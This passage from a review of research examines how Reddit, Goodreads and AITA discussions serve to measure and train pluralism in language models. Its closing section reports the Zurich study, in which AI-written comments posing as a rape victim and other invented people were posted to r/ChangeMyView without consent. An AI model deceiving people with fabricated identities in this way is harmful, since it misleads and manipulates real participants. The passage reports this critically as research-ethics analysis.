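Sample size had a large effect on coverage. With only 200 new responses about the rope, people covered 0.63 of the reference set. Models fell further behind people on unusual responses than on typical ones. For the rope, the best setting reached 70% of the human score overall but 41% among the most unusual 30% of the reference set.

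People scored slightly lower than models on the equivalent of validity. About 90% of the new human suggestions for the rope were close to something in the reference set, compared with 94% for models. At the lower temperature, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.6% but covered less than a tenth of the human suggestions. A model can therefore score higher than people on validity by repeating the most common ideas.

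The size of the gap between models and people depends heavily on the cutoff. For the rope, the models' coverage was 21% of people's with the strictest cutoff and 76% with the loosest. The models covered less than people in all three tasks at every cutoff, so that finding is much better supported than any particular figure. The fan fiction data don't identify authors, so one author's stories could be in both halves, which may make the human scores a little high. The models are also small and fairly old.

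These were creative tasks. For moral and policy questions, the right baseline depends on what the model has to do. Ten commenters will often repeat one another, whereas a model asked for ten different opinions can avoid repetition, so it would be fairer to compare the model with one person who also has to list ten.

### Single points and whole perspectives in book reviews

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, tested another part of the method, the choice between counting separate points and counting whole outlooks. They used Goodreads reviews because these contain plenty of opinion but are not mainly about politics. For each book, they grouped the sentences of 1,000 human reviews by meaning and called each group an aspect. They then described each review by its mix of aspects and sorted the reviews into five groups, called perspectives.

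The results below are for models that wrote each review as a different invented persona.

| Model | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.5% | 50.4% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, though some of the gaps are small. Gemini 2.5 mentioned nearly everything people mentioned but combined the points in far fewer ways. Held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives.

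That human figure may come from 500 reviews per book, while the models wrote 100 for most books. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap, since a perspective held by 5% of reviewers would be missing from a sample of 100 reviews less than 1% of the time. Review length is a more serious concern. The researchers describe counting aspects in each review when they formed the groups, so long and short reviews could end up in different groups even if they express similar opinions. A model that always writes reviews of about the same length would cover few groups as a result.

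Majer and colleagues also found that models underrepresent rare aspects even when coverage is high. Coverage can miss this because an aspect counts as covered if just one review in the whole set mentions it. If people raise a point in 5% of reviews and a model raises it in 1%, the point still has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 model reviews, but a user who asks for one review has only a 1% chance of seeing it.

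Grouping by meaning also sometimes combined opposite opinions. One group contained both "Read this book before you die" and a comment from someone who couldn't see why the book was on so many recommended lists. Both are about the book's reputation, but a model that only praised the book would get credit for covering the group.

### Views that are missing from the reference set

Validity counts every view outside the reference set as a mistake, which is fair only if the set is nearly complete. Zhu and Lazar tested this by asking 11 models to write their own scoring criteria for MoReBench's dilemmas, the same task the philosophers had done. They compared the lists for 100 dilemmas and counted a point as unique to one side only if both a search by meaning and GPT-5.4 found no match on the other side. The models had 5,748 unique points and the philosophers 2,542, even though the researchers had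 chosen dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points.

These totals combine 11 comparisons, so a single omission by a philosopher can count up to 11 times. On average, comparing one model with the philosopher on one dilemma yields about five points unique to the model and two unique to the philosopher. Many of the models' extra points are about how to reason or present an answer. The category of practical wisdom and framing, which includes suggesting concrete steps, accounts for 2,559 of them, compared with 542 for philosophers. For consequences, duties and roles combined, the totals are nearly even, at 1,448 for models and 1,330 for philosophers.

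GPT-5.4 had the largest surplus of unique points of any model (741 to 167), but it also helped determine which points were unique. Its lists were also longer than the philosophers', at about 36 criteria per dilemma versus 23 in a sample of 100. The counts are therefore good evidence that expert lists are incomplete, but weak evidence that models cover twice as much as experts.

Some of the missing points are clearly sound. In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write about a favourite band after allegations of misconduct against its singer. GPT-5.4 missed the philosopher's point that the other band members may be blameless, but it included the journalist's lifelong fandom as a possible source of bias, which the philosopher's list lacked. If that list were the reference set, the fandom point would lower GPT-5.4's validity score.

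Whether an unmatched view is an invention depends on what the model claims about it. "Some residents want a toll on drivers" is a claim about people and is false if no resident wants one, but an argument such as "A toll would also reduce traffic" can be sound even if nobody has made it. Wu and Bodhwani define Overton pluralism in terms of views with human support, so a new argument doesn't count until some people endorse it. The definition by Sorensen and colleagues also admits answers supported by suggestive evidence, so it could include the argument before anyone endorses it.

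A reference set can be used to estimate how incomplete it is. In the invented thread on compulsory voting, three of the eight atomic opinions were the only ones in their group. The Good–Turing method, a standard way to estimate how much a sample has missed, uses this share, 3/8, as the chance that the next opinion will be new. The next commenter would therefore have an expected validity of about 0.62. The model in that example scored 0.60, which looks poor against 1.00 but is almost the same as the score expected of a person. Eight opinions are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation is easy and would be useful for any thread with many one-off views.

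A researcher could classify the remaining unmatched views by first searching for them in other threads on the same question. Recruited participants could then say whether they hold any of the views that are still unmatched, or at least find them reasonable. A view that no participant holds or finds reasonable is much more likely to be an error than one that 30 commenters happened not to mention.

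### Models that may have read the thread

Discussion sites supply training text for language models, so a model may have been trained on the thread that a researcher uses to test it. If it reproduces that thread from memory, its high coverage may not carry over to a new question. But if a model can give the arguments about car-free streets because it was trained on other threads in which hundreds of people made them, it has the knowledge that the test is meant to detect.

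Majer and colleagues looked for Goodreads pages in DCLM, a public collection of web text used to train the OLMo models. Of their 100 books, 77 appeared in it. Across all the books they could match, the collection contained about 132,000 of 16.1 million reviews, or 0.8%. The OLMo models therefore had access to many human reviews, though this doesn't show that they can recall any. Access wasn't enough to give them the range of perspectives that people had.

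The usual precaution is to test models on threads written after their training data ended, as Russo and colleagues tried to do for the GPT models. If the developer's stated cutoff date is correct and no later stage of training used newer text, the model can't have memorised the thread. It may still have read an older thread on the same question, and a model with web access could look up the new one. Developers also train later models on later text, so a thread from 2024 may have been new to that year's models but offers little assurance about models released in 2026.

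Choosing between older and newer data also involves a trade-off. The Goodreads reviews were collected by 2017, so language models are very unlikely to have written them, but the reviews have had years to enter training data. Recent threads are less likely to be in the training data but more likely to contain AI-written comments.

Rewriting a post removes the exact wording that might prompt a model to recall it, but it usually leaves the story intact. A dispute between two sisters who work at the same restaurant is recognisable in any wording. The filter used by Russo and colleagues doesn't rule out recall either, because a model can remember a story without linking it to the subreddit. Retelling a story can itself change a model's verdict, so a different score after rewriting isn't clear evidence of memorisation.

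A more direct test would use pairs of threads on the same question, one from before the model's training cutoff and one from after it. If the model covers the older thread better, and new human commenters do equally well on both, recall becomes a plausible explanation. The newer thread might mention events the model couldn't know about, such as the opening of a tram line, so the researcher would have to exclude views that depend on those events before comparing scores.

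## Prompting and training models with discussion data

Researchers also use discussion data to change how models answer, either by describing a community's values in the prompt or by training a model on the community's text and votes. To show that this works, they need evidence from people that was not in the prompt or training data. Otherwise, the model may only have learned to match one forum, or even one set of threads.

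### Dynamic Moral Profiling, step by step

Russo and colleagues designed Dynamic Moral Profiling to bring models' verdicts and values closer to those of AITA commenters. The method starts with how often the commenters' explanations invoke each of the 60 values. For each topic, it then draws a new set of frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which randomly divides a whole into shares.

Suppose there are only three values, and that autonomy makes up 50% of all mentions, care 30% and honesty 20%. Each draw produces three shares that add up to 100%. One topic might get 62%, 25% and 13%, and another 41%, 32% and 27%. Over many draws the averages are 50%, 30% and 20%. A setting called α controls how far a draw strays from them. For a value with average share $m$, the standard deviation is

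$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha+1}}$$

Russo and colleagues use α = 10, which gives autonomy a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. It would be 35 points with α = 1 and 7 points with α = 50.

The method next draws individual value profiles from the topic's shares. If a profile consisted of five draws, it might contain autonomy three times and care twice, giving them weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and leaving the remaining value at 0. The prompt lists the values with their weights and includes an instruction to base the judgment entirely on them. A dilemma with 32 human verdicts gets 32 profiles, and the model answers once for each. The profiles contain no information about what the commenters decided.

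It is unclear how much the profiles reflect the topic. Russo and colleagues describe fitting a distribution to each topic, but their formula contains only the overall frequencies and α. The usual approach would add the topic's own counts. If a topic had 1,000 mentions and 20% were of autonomy, the estimate for autonomy would then be 20.3% with α = 10 and 21.4% with α = 50, so α would hardly matter. In their tests, however, the average gap between models and commenters was 8.0 percentage points with α = 10, 14.2 with α = 50 and 18.2 with α = 1. Random variation between profiles may therefore explain much of the profiles' effect.

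### What the profiles improved

The main result is that the gap in verdicts fell from 22 percentage points to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement over their best baseline, drawing answers from all ten models. The introduction describes this as better alignment with human values, but the 64.3% figure measures verdicts. The reported 13.1% gain in value diversity matches the rise in normalised entropy from 0.46 to 0.52, still below the 0.57 for people. The ten most common values made up 51.3% of models' mentions, down from 81.6%.

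Two further baselines used profiles based on the six concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, and neither improved on the earlier results. This suggests that varying the prompt isn't enough, although six concerns allow less variety than 60 values. Shuffling the proportions of the 60 values in the profiles would be a better control, because it would show whether the human frequencies matter.

The main test used the same dilemmas that supplied the value frequencies. Russo and colleagues also chose the α that gave the smallest gap, and they don't mention using a separate set of dilemmas to choose it. The published paper adds a test, absent from their preprint, on 300 other AITA dilemmas. In that test, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%, and entropy rose only from 0.47 to 0.50. This result better estimates how the method performs on new dilemmas, though only those from the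 same subreddit.

The main result is also suspiciously good. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, which is below the noise floor of about 10 points calculated earlier for evenly split dilemmas. Even a model whose answer probabilities exactly matched each thread's split would show an average gap of about 7 points on evenly split dilemmas, because its 32 answers would vary by chance. A 5-point gap would make sense if the researchers averaged several runs before comparing them with the human verdicts, but then the comparison with the baseline would be fair only if they averaged the baseline's runs too.

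All of this concerns distributional pluralism. A user who asks once still sees only one profile's verdict, so Russo and colleagues also tried combining several profiles into a single explanation. They showed 100 recruited participants five dilemmas each, with a combined explanation and an ordinary one for every dilemma. Participants rated the combined version higher for reflecting several reasonable perspectives (4.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.11). They preferred it overall in 51.6% of comparisons, a result the researchers report as statistically significant. But that is 258 of 500 choices, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time.

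### Votes as the preferences of a community

Ordinary preference training uses one reward for everybody. To address this, *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) adds the name of a subreddit to each question to indicate whose preferences the model is learning. The model can then learn to answer a question about immigration differently for r/Conservative than for a liberal community.

The ComPRed dataset has about 1.37 million pairs of comments from 187 subreddits on science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. A comment counts as preferred if it was posted later than the other but received at least twice as many upvotes. The timing rule matters because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. The dataset includes only direct replies to questions, and at most five pairs per thread. More than half of the training pairs come from the subreddits on gender and sexuality.

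Llama 2 7B was first trained to write the preferred comments, then trained with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred comment in each pair more likely relative to the other. A second model was trained the same way, but without subreddit names.

The researchers had real votes on test threads but used them only in a preliminary experiment with reward models. Adding the subreddit's name made the models slightly better at predicting which comment got more votes. Accuracy started at 63% to 66% and rose by 0.1 percentage points in science, 0.3 in finance, 0.8 in politics, 1.1 in history and 1.2 in gender. The gains may be small because communities agree about much of what makes a comment good, and because a question often reveals which subreddit it came from. The second explanation fits the finding that the name helped the final model more when the subreddit was harder to guess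 from the question.

The effects look larger when GPT-4 judges the final models' answers. The researchers told GPT-4 the subreddit and asked which answer would get more upvotes. It chose the model with subreddit names 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. When they gave that model a random subreddit's name instead, it won only 41% of comparisons with the correctly labelled version in politics and 48% in finance. The subreddit name changes the answers, but GPT-4 may be choosing answers that fit its stereotype of the community.

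For the human test, Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they found people who resembled them. For example, women who used Reddit judged answers for r/AskWomen. About 42% of the annotators were new to the subreddit they judged, and prepared by browsing it for five to ten minutes. The annotators, too, guessed which answer would get more upvotes. They favoured the model with subreddit names in 46.5% of judgments and the other model in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, and results for history were mixed.

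Some of the difference may come from writing quality. On average, at least one of three annotators marked 18.8% of the other model's answers as gibberish, compared with 14.2% for the model with names. Nobody posted the answers to the subreddits, so it is unknown whether members would have voted for them.

### Consulting smaller models from several communities

Retraining a large model for every community is expensive, and developers of closed models don't let outsiders do it. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the large model unchanged and has it use the output of six small ones. Three are trained on news and three on social media text, including Reddit, and each set has one model for left-leaning, one for centrist and one for right-leaning text.

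The large model uses the small models' comments differently for each kind of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it combines all six comments into one reply. For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on it. For distributional pluralism, it reads each comment separately, gives each possible answer a probability, and averages the probabilities across comments. For example, if the model favours car-free streets with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 after reading three comments, the equally weighted average is 0.57. The weights are equal by default, but could instead follow each group's share of the population.

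The Overton test measured the share of values from ValuePrism that appeared in each reply. ValuePrism is a dataset of everyday situations, with relevant values, rights and duties that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The method raised this share from 19% to 36% with Llama 2 70B as the large model and from 17% to 29% with the 13B version. With the 7B version the share fell from 17% to 15%, so the method depends on a model that can summarise well. Five annotators also compared 100 pairs of replies, and they picked the combined replies as more pluralistic more often than those of any baseline, including a prompt that asked for diverse perspectives.

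When the large model summarized the small models' comments, its reply reflected only 51% of them on average, and about a third of its sentences contained something that was in none of the comments. Comments from the models trained on social media were reflected more often than those from the news models (58% against 45%). A community's views can therefore be missing from the reply even if the community has its own model.

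### Questions from AskReddit and values from crowd workers

The Moral Integrity Corpus (2022) takes questions, but not views, from Reddit. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), it contains chatbot answers to morally subjective questions from r/AskReddit. Three crowd workers annotated each answer. Each worker wrote a relevant rule of thumb, such as a general statement about what people should do, and marked whether the answer agreed with it and which of six moral concerns the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

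Adams and colleagues turned these labels into a test of steering. For each concern, an answer gets +1 from a worker if it agrees with a rule involving that concern, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 otherwise. They sum the three workers' scores and rescale the total to between 0 and 1. A target profile sets a desired level for one or more concerns, and the model must choose the answer closest to that profile.

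The method asks a language model to score every answer on each concern, after showing it five similar questions with scored answers. A formula then picks the answer whose scores are closest to the target. Suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority. An answer scored 0.83 and 0.50 is √(0.17² + 0.50²) ≈ 0.53 from the target, and one scored 0.50 and 0.33 is √(0.50² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.60 away, so the formula picks the first. Because the model never chooses an answer directly, its preference for answers that score high on every concern has less influence.

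The improvement is small. Across all 117,649 possible targets, the method chose correctly 55% of the time with Llama 3.2 3B and 56% with Mistral 7B, where chance is about 50%. Averaging several runs on a sample of 60 targets gave 58.1% with the 3B model, compared with 55.1% for describing the target in the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B reached only 58.9%. On a second dataset, about qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, the larger model raised accuracy from 59% to 68%.

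The moral labels may be part of the problem. A score of 0.5 can mean either that no worker thought an answer involved loyalty or that one worker's +1 cancelled another's −1, and these cases look identical in the target. The targets are also combinations of numbers, not profiles of real people. The human evidence here is three crowd workers' reading of a chatbot's answer, and the views of the AskReddit users who replied to the same questions are not used.

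### Rewarding a model for covering more views

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a model to include several views in its replies without input from other models. Fu, Son and Bogunovic first showed small models example replies, each with a list of perspectives and a summary. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

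The score includes up to 1.5 for covering a reference set of views, up to 0.3 for not repeating perspectives, and up to 0.2 for correct formatting. A program matches each perspective to at most one reference view, so a vague sentence can't earn credit for several views.

Suppose the reference set has ten views, and the model lists eight distinct perspectives, five of which match. Coverage of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.9, and full marks for the other two parts bring the total to 1.4. The three unmatched perspectives don't lower the reward, so it encourages coverage but not validity, apart from the penalty for repetition. When the researchers removed that penalty, replies kept getting longer during training.

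The reference views come from ValuePrism's machine-written lists, not from discussion threads, although the researchers call them human. The researchers removed near-duplicates and had another model, Qwen3-14B, write extra perspectives for situations with too few. People then checked these additions.

The table compares results on unseen ValuePrism situations with results on OvertonBench, whose reference views come from recruited participants. The first score, out of 100, measures how strongly a reply implies the reference views.

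| Model | ValuePrism situations | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after this training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

The training improved Qwen3-8B's results on both tests, but the trained model had a clear lead over GPT-5.4 on the first and none on the second. Part of that lead probably came from learning what ValuePrism's lists look like. The prompt for the untrained models asked for historical, technical and economic viewpoints, among others, while ValuePrism contains values, rights and duties, so a model could follow the prompt well and still miss many of the reference views.

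The OvertonBench scores also come from the modified judging prompt, which asks only whether a reply contains at least one clear perspective that matches a participant's view. This favours models trained to list perspectives. The judge's scores also can't be checked against human ratings, because OvertonBench's participants answered the original question.

### What carries over from the forum

These methods draw very different information from online discussions. Dynamic Moral Profiling uses how often values appear in AITA comments. A user in Lagos who asks about supporting an older relative would get profiles based on what mostly English-speaking, probably Western commenters mention. We can't tell from the tests so far whether that helps, because every dilemma came from AITA.

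ComPO tunes a model to the preferences of the people who vote in each subreddit. This can correct a model's existing lean, as the result for r/Conservative suggests, but it treats each subreddit as having a single preference because Reddit publishes only vote totals. A conservative who disagrees with most of r/Conservative therefore gains no influence over the model. Kumar and colleagues warn that this kind of training could reinforce echo chambers.

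The clearest measurement of skew comes from *Modular Pluralism*, which compared models that drew on Reddit and news text with national surveys. The method brought models' answers closer to the survey results by 26% for the United States but only 9% for Nigeria. For Llama 2 13B without alignment training, the distance from the survey results fell from 0.283 to 0.217 for the United States but rose from 0.274 to 0.296 for Nigeria. The paper attributes the uneven gains to the small models' training text, which is mostly American and Western.

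Changing the weights of the six small models could balance left-wing and right-wing views, but it couldn't add views that all six lacked. Adding a seventh model, trained on descriptions of African cultures, reduced the average distance for Nigeria and Kenya by about 7%.

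## Which expressed views should count

*Modular Pluralism* added a model trained on descriptions of African cultures. This was a decision about whose views should count, and no measurement could have settled it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any system meant to follow society's views requires such decisions, because society has no single view. Its designers must decide who has standing (whose views the system takes into account), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to the system, because any process for making them needs participants and rules from the start. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which men had to vote for because only men had votes.

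### Standing, measurement and aggregation in a thread

A researcher who uses every comment in a thread about car-free streets counts only the views of people who commented and whose comments the moderators left up. That group may include cyclists from other cities, and it leaves out young children, who might gain the most from streets without cars. On r/AmITheAsshole, the other person in the conflict, such as a sister or roommate, usually doesn't comment.

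Baum also asks whether to exclude people with antisocial views. Including everyone can go badly, as it did when Twitter users quickly taught obscenities to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with them. But excluding people requires a definition of "antisocial", and Baum points out that ideas about who is mentally unfit have changed dramatically.

How views are measured matters because people don't have one consistent set of views. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ranged from −6% (the future matters more than the present) to infinity (the future doesn't matter at all). Much of that range seems to come from differences in how researchers questioned or observed people. Similarly, a resident could write a comment in favour of car-free streets, upvote a joke against them and then drive to the shops,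 but a dataset of comments would record only the first of these.

The method used to combine views can change the result even when everyone agrees on the data. Suppose 900 people comment in a city's subreddit and 40% of them support car-free streets, while 50 people comment in each of two smaller subreddits, one for cyclists and one for walkers, where support is 90%. Pooling all 1,000 people gives 45% support, while averaging the three subreddits' percentages gives 73%. Baum compares this kind of effect to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw district lines to their own advantage.

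Sometimes there is no majority view to find. Imagine three equal groups of commenters on library fines:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep fines | Halve them | Abolish them |
| B | Halve them | Abolish them | Keep fines |
| C | Abolish them | Keep fines | Halve them |

Two thirds of a group can prefer keeping fines to halving them, while two thirds prefer halving them to abolishing them and two thirds prefer abolishing them to keeping them. This cycle is called Condorcet's paradox. A discussion thread would rarely reveal it, because few commenters rank all the options.

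A dataset that only lists views avoids much of this because it doesn't have to choose between them, but the rule for deciding which views to include then matters more.

### From "people say this" to "a model should present this"

If 40 of 100 commenters write that a landlord may refuse Roma tenants, the thread is good evidence that many commenters think so. But treating that as a reason for a model to present refusal as an option when a landlord asks for advice requires a further premise about why people's views should guide the model. Baum discusses two such premises.

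One premise for counting the crowd's views is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This applies fairly well to residents discussing their streets, but badly to strangers judging a family quarrel. In the landlord's case, the people most affected are the Roma tenants, who may not be in the thread. The other premise is that many people together judge better than one person alone. This argument is circular unless the standard for better judgment comes from outside the crowd. A researcher who has such a standard has already made the ethical choice that the crowd was supposed to make.

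A more modest premise is that users benefit from knowing what other people think. That justifies telling the landlord that this prejudice is common and explaining the case against it, but it doesn't justify offering the prejudice as advice.

### Three rules for admitting a view

The refusal to rent to Roma is a useful test of any admission rule because it is cruel but can be popular. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a majority of people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views. Baum gives an example of a rare but well-argued view, the philosopher David Benatar's position that it is wrong to have children. Benatar argues that bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them, and he accepts that humanity should therefore die out. Baum uses the case to show that careful reflection can lead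 to conclusions most people would consider worse.

The simplest rule is to admit any view that someone voiced. Both views get in if at least one commenter mentions Benatar's. This suits an archive, but it lets a single troll or fake account add a view.

Requiring a minimum level of support excludes the lone troll, but it also excludes Benatar's view and admits the cruel one. It is also unreliable in small threads. Suppose the minimum is 5%, which means at least two comments in a thread of 30. Even if commenters were a random sample, a view held by exactly 5% of people would appear in at least two comments only 45% of the time.

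A rule that admits only reasonable views is meant to do better on both cases, but much depends on what "reasonable" means. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if a large part of the population supports it, so the cruel view would be admitted unless the designers add a separate restriction, for example on safety grounds. Their definition of a "correct" answer is more troubling. It includes any answer that an overwhelming majority of people "across various backgrounds" would agree with, so a nearly universal prejudice would count as correct. Requiring agreement across backgrounds helps only if the backgrounds include the people the prejudice is about.

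The political philosopher John Rawls offered a stricter idea of the reasonable in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that people who think carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion, morality and the good life, because the evidence is complex, people weigh it differently, and their experiences differ. He called this disagreement "reasonable pluralism" and distinguished it from the mere existence of many views, some of them foolish or cruel. For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to live by fair terms that others could also accept, and don't try to use state power to impose their whole outlook on everyone else.

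A view's popularity doesn't matter in this test. Refusing Roma tenants fails because the landlord denies them the equal footing that he or she would expect. Benatar's view passes as a belief people may live by, but a law against having children would fail.

| Rule | Refusing Roma tenants | Not having children |
|---|---|---|
| Someone voiced it | In | In, if anyone mentions it |
| Enough people support it | In | Out |
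| Reasonable, by evidence or support | In, unless a separate restriction removes it | In, if the evidence seems good enough |
| Reasonable in Rawls's sense | Out | In, as a personal belief |

Rawls's test gives the most attractive results for filtering a reference set, but Rawls designed it for the principles that citizens can fairly impose on one another through law, not the opinions they may hear about in conversation. It is also hard to apply to a two-line comment, which seldom shows what terms the writer would accept from others.

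### Who decides what is reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people about which answers are reasonable. This is better than asking which answers they agree with, since many people who reject Benatar's conclusion might still call the argument reasonable. But in a place where most people are prejudiced against Roma, most may also call the prejudice reasonable. A panel of experts could overrule them, but someone would have to choose the panel, which is another decision about whose views count.

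Any panel also has the blind spots of its time. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill's observation that a belief everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in the next, and give the justification of slavery and homophobia as examples. In 1950 a panel of respected professionals might well have excluded the view that gay couples should be able to marry, which later generations came to accept. This risk is a strong argument for keeping rare views even when they seem wrong.

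Whether it is worse to exclude a good argument or include a cruel view depends on how the dataset is used. A research archive should admit views generously, because people who rely on it won't see the arguments it leaves out. A chatbot can harm someone directly if it presents a cruel view as respectable advice. Researchers can keep every view in the archive and label whether a model should present it, recording who decided and why. Other researchers could then disagree with the label without collecting the thread again.

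### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi, a model introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), turned recorded judgments into verdicts. The Allen Institute for AI put a public version online that October. Users typed in a situation and got a short judgment such as "it's wrong". According to the Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

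Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments. Many of the situations came from Reddit, partly through *Social Chemistry 101*, but crowd workers made the judgments. The dispute is therefore about crowd workers' judgments rather than AITA verdicts, though the same arguments apply to both.

Talat and colleagues published their first critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), about a month after the Delphi paper. Their central argument starts from the premise that a model like Delphi can, at best, reproduce the answers a particular population would have given at a particular time. Its answers could help describe people's ethics if researchers checked them against surveys and other established methods. But a moral judgment is a claim about what someone ought to do, so in their view a system that produces one is prescribing, whatever its designers intended.

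They add that combining many people's judgments treats the common view as the correct one. Averaging works for guesses about the weight of an ox because someone can weigh the ox. Moral judgments can't be checked that way, and their average may just reflect the status quo. People change moral views by arguing about them, and users can't argue with a system that presents its output as common sense and has nobody in particular responsible for it.

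They also see a contradiction in the claim that Delphi's data are diverse. Conflicting judgments are valuable in a description, but a system that must give one verdict can't follow all of them. This objection is strong against Delphi but much weaker against a model that lists several views. Three of Delphi's researchers, Liwei Jiang, Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi, later worked on the roadmap that set out the three kinds of pluralism.

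In the later published version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgments of US participants. They release the data "without necessarily endorsing the correctness or appropriateness of those judgements", and write that Delphi isn't ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethics. They defend learning from examples, arguing that abstract rules are hard to apply to real situations and that using many people's judgments reduces the influence of the researchers' own values, though they acknowledge it can't remove that influence.

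Jiang and colleagues also appeal to Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for general principles behind people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that ethics has to work "from both ends", with principles and judgments correcting each other, a method called reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowd judgments contain shared prejudices and that their model, Delphi, supplies only the judgments and not the principles needed to correct them.

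To measure bias in Delphi, its developers combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of these statements. The figure fell to 0.7% after they trained Delphi on new crowd judgments of about 78,000 questions from the public demo, many of which were about race, gender and other identities. They also built a version that combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".

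This reply is a large concession, because if principles have to correct the crowd's judgments, someone has to choose those principles, and here the researchers did. The appeal to Rawls's 1951 procedure is also loose. Rawls restricted it to considered judgments by people with suitable knowledge and impartiality, and crowd workers reading one-line situations are far from meeting those conditions.

The human rights test also shows how easily descriptions of the world can be confused with judgments about how it should be. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi's rate of disagreement fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreements may therefore have described a world in which people lack these rights, but a user who saw the answer "no" could not have known whether it was a description or a judgment.

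Wording answers as reports of what people said could partly address Talat and colleagues' objection. "Most of the US crowd workers we asked called this wrong" is a factual claim that a user can check, question or ignore, while "it's wrong" is a verdict, and the objection applies fully only to the verdict. But Delphi gave verdicts, and a disclaimer on the website didn't change the form of its answers.

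### When a record becomes a target

There is a good case for recording what people say without judging it. Researchers can report widespread prejudice in a survey without endorsing it, and leaving out prejudiced answers would make the survey useless to anyone trying to reduce prejudice. Likewise, researchers who study moderation, or who want to know whether a model can recognise a cruel argument, need data that includes the cruel arguments in online threads. Simulating a population's survey answers also requires including its unpleasant opinions.

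The case breaks down when developers train a model to reproduce the record. Suppose 70% of the judgments about a situation are "it's fine" and 30% are "it's cruel". Standard training minimises the model's average surprise at the data, which for this situation is

$$L(p) = -0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model answers "it's fine". The minimum is at $p = 0.7$, so an ideal model would match the crowd. But if the developers then have the model give its most likely answer, every user hears "it's fine". Nobody has argued that the majority is right. The training objective and that setting have the same effect as if someone had.

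Giving answers in proportion to the views expressed doesn't solve the problem, because 70% of users would still get "it's fine" as advice. Proportional answers might be appropriate in a simulation of public opinion, where the researcher knows what they represent.

A benchmark can gradually become a target. If one of the five views in a reference set is the refusal to rent to Roma, a model that leaves it out can't score above 0.80 for coverage. As long as researchers use the score only to describe models, they can explain the missing 0.20. Once developers use scores to choose between models, or use coverage as a reward in training, they have an incentive to make their models include the view. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. Matching those judgments is a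 reasonable goal for a model that describes people's views, but setting the same goal for a model that gives advice means assuming that the people are right.

### Consent to collecting old posts

Someone who asks Reddit whether they were wrong to miss a wedding is not posting to contribute training data. Their post may also describe other people, such as a sister, who never agreed to appear on Reddit. Researchers usually justify using the posts on the grounds that they are public. A 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board", according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* The same article describes a study of Reddit posts that its authors retracted after the community complained, even though they had ethical approval.

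Reddit also sells access to what its users write. Under its user agreement, users keep ownership of their posts but give the company a broad licence that it can pass on to others. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), OpenAI has an agreement with Reddit to train models on its content. Such agreements may show that a developer has the platform's permission, but they are weak evidence that users meaningfully agreed, especially those who posted years before chatbots existed and have since left the site.

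The harm to any one user from collecting old posts is usually small, but some practices increase it. Quoting a post word for word can let a reader find its author with a search engine. Keeping text that users have deleted or changed overrides their decision. Lourie and colleagues had a good scientific reason to recover the original wording of edited AITA posts, since commenters had judged that version, but some posters may have made their edits to protect someone's privacy.

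### The Zurich experiment

By contrast, the University of Zurich researchers intervened in live discussions by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView. Their accounts posed as a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The subreddit bans AI-written comments, and the researchers did not ask its members or moderators for permission.

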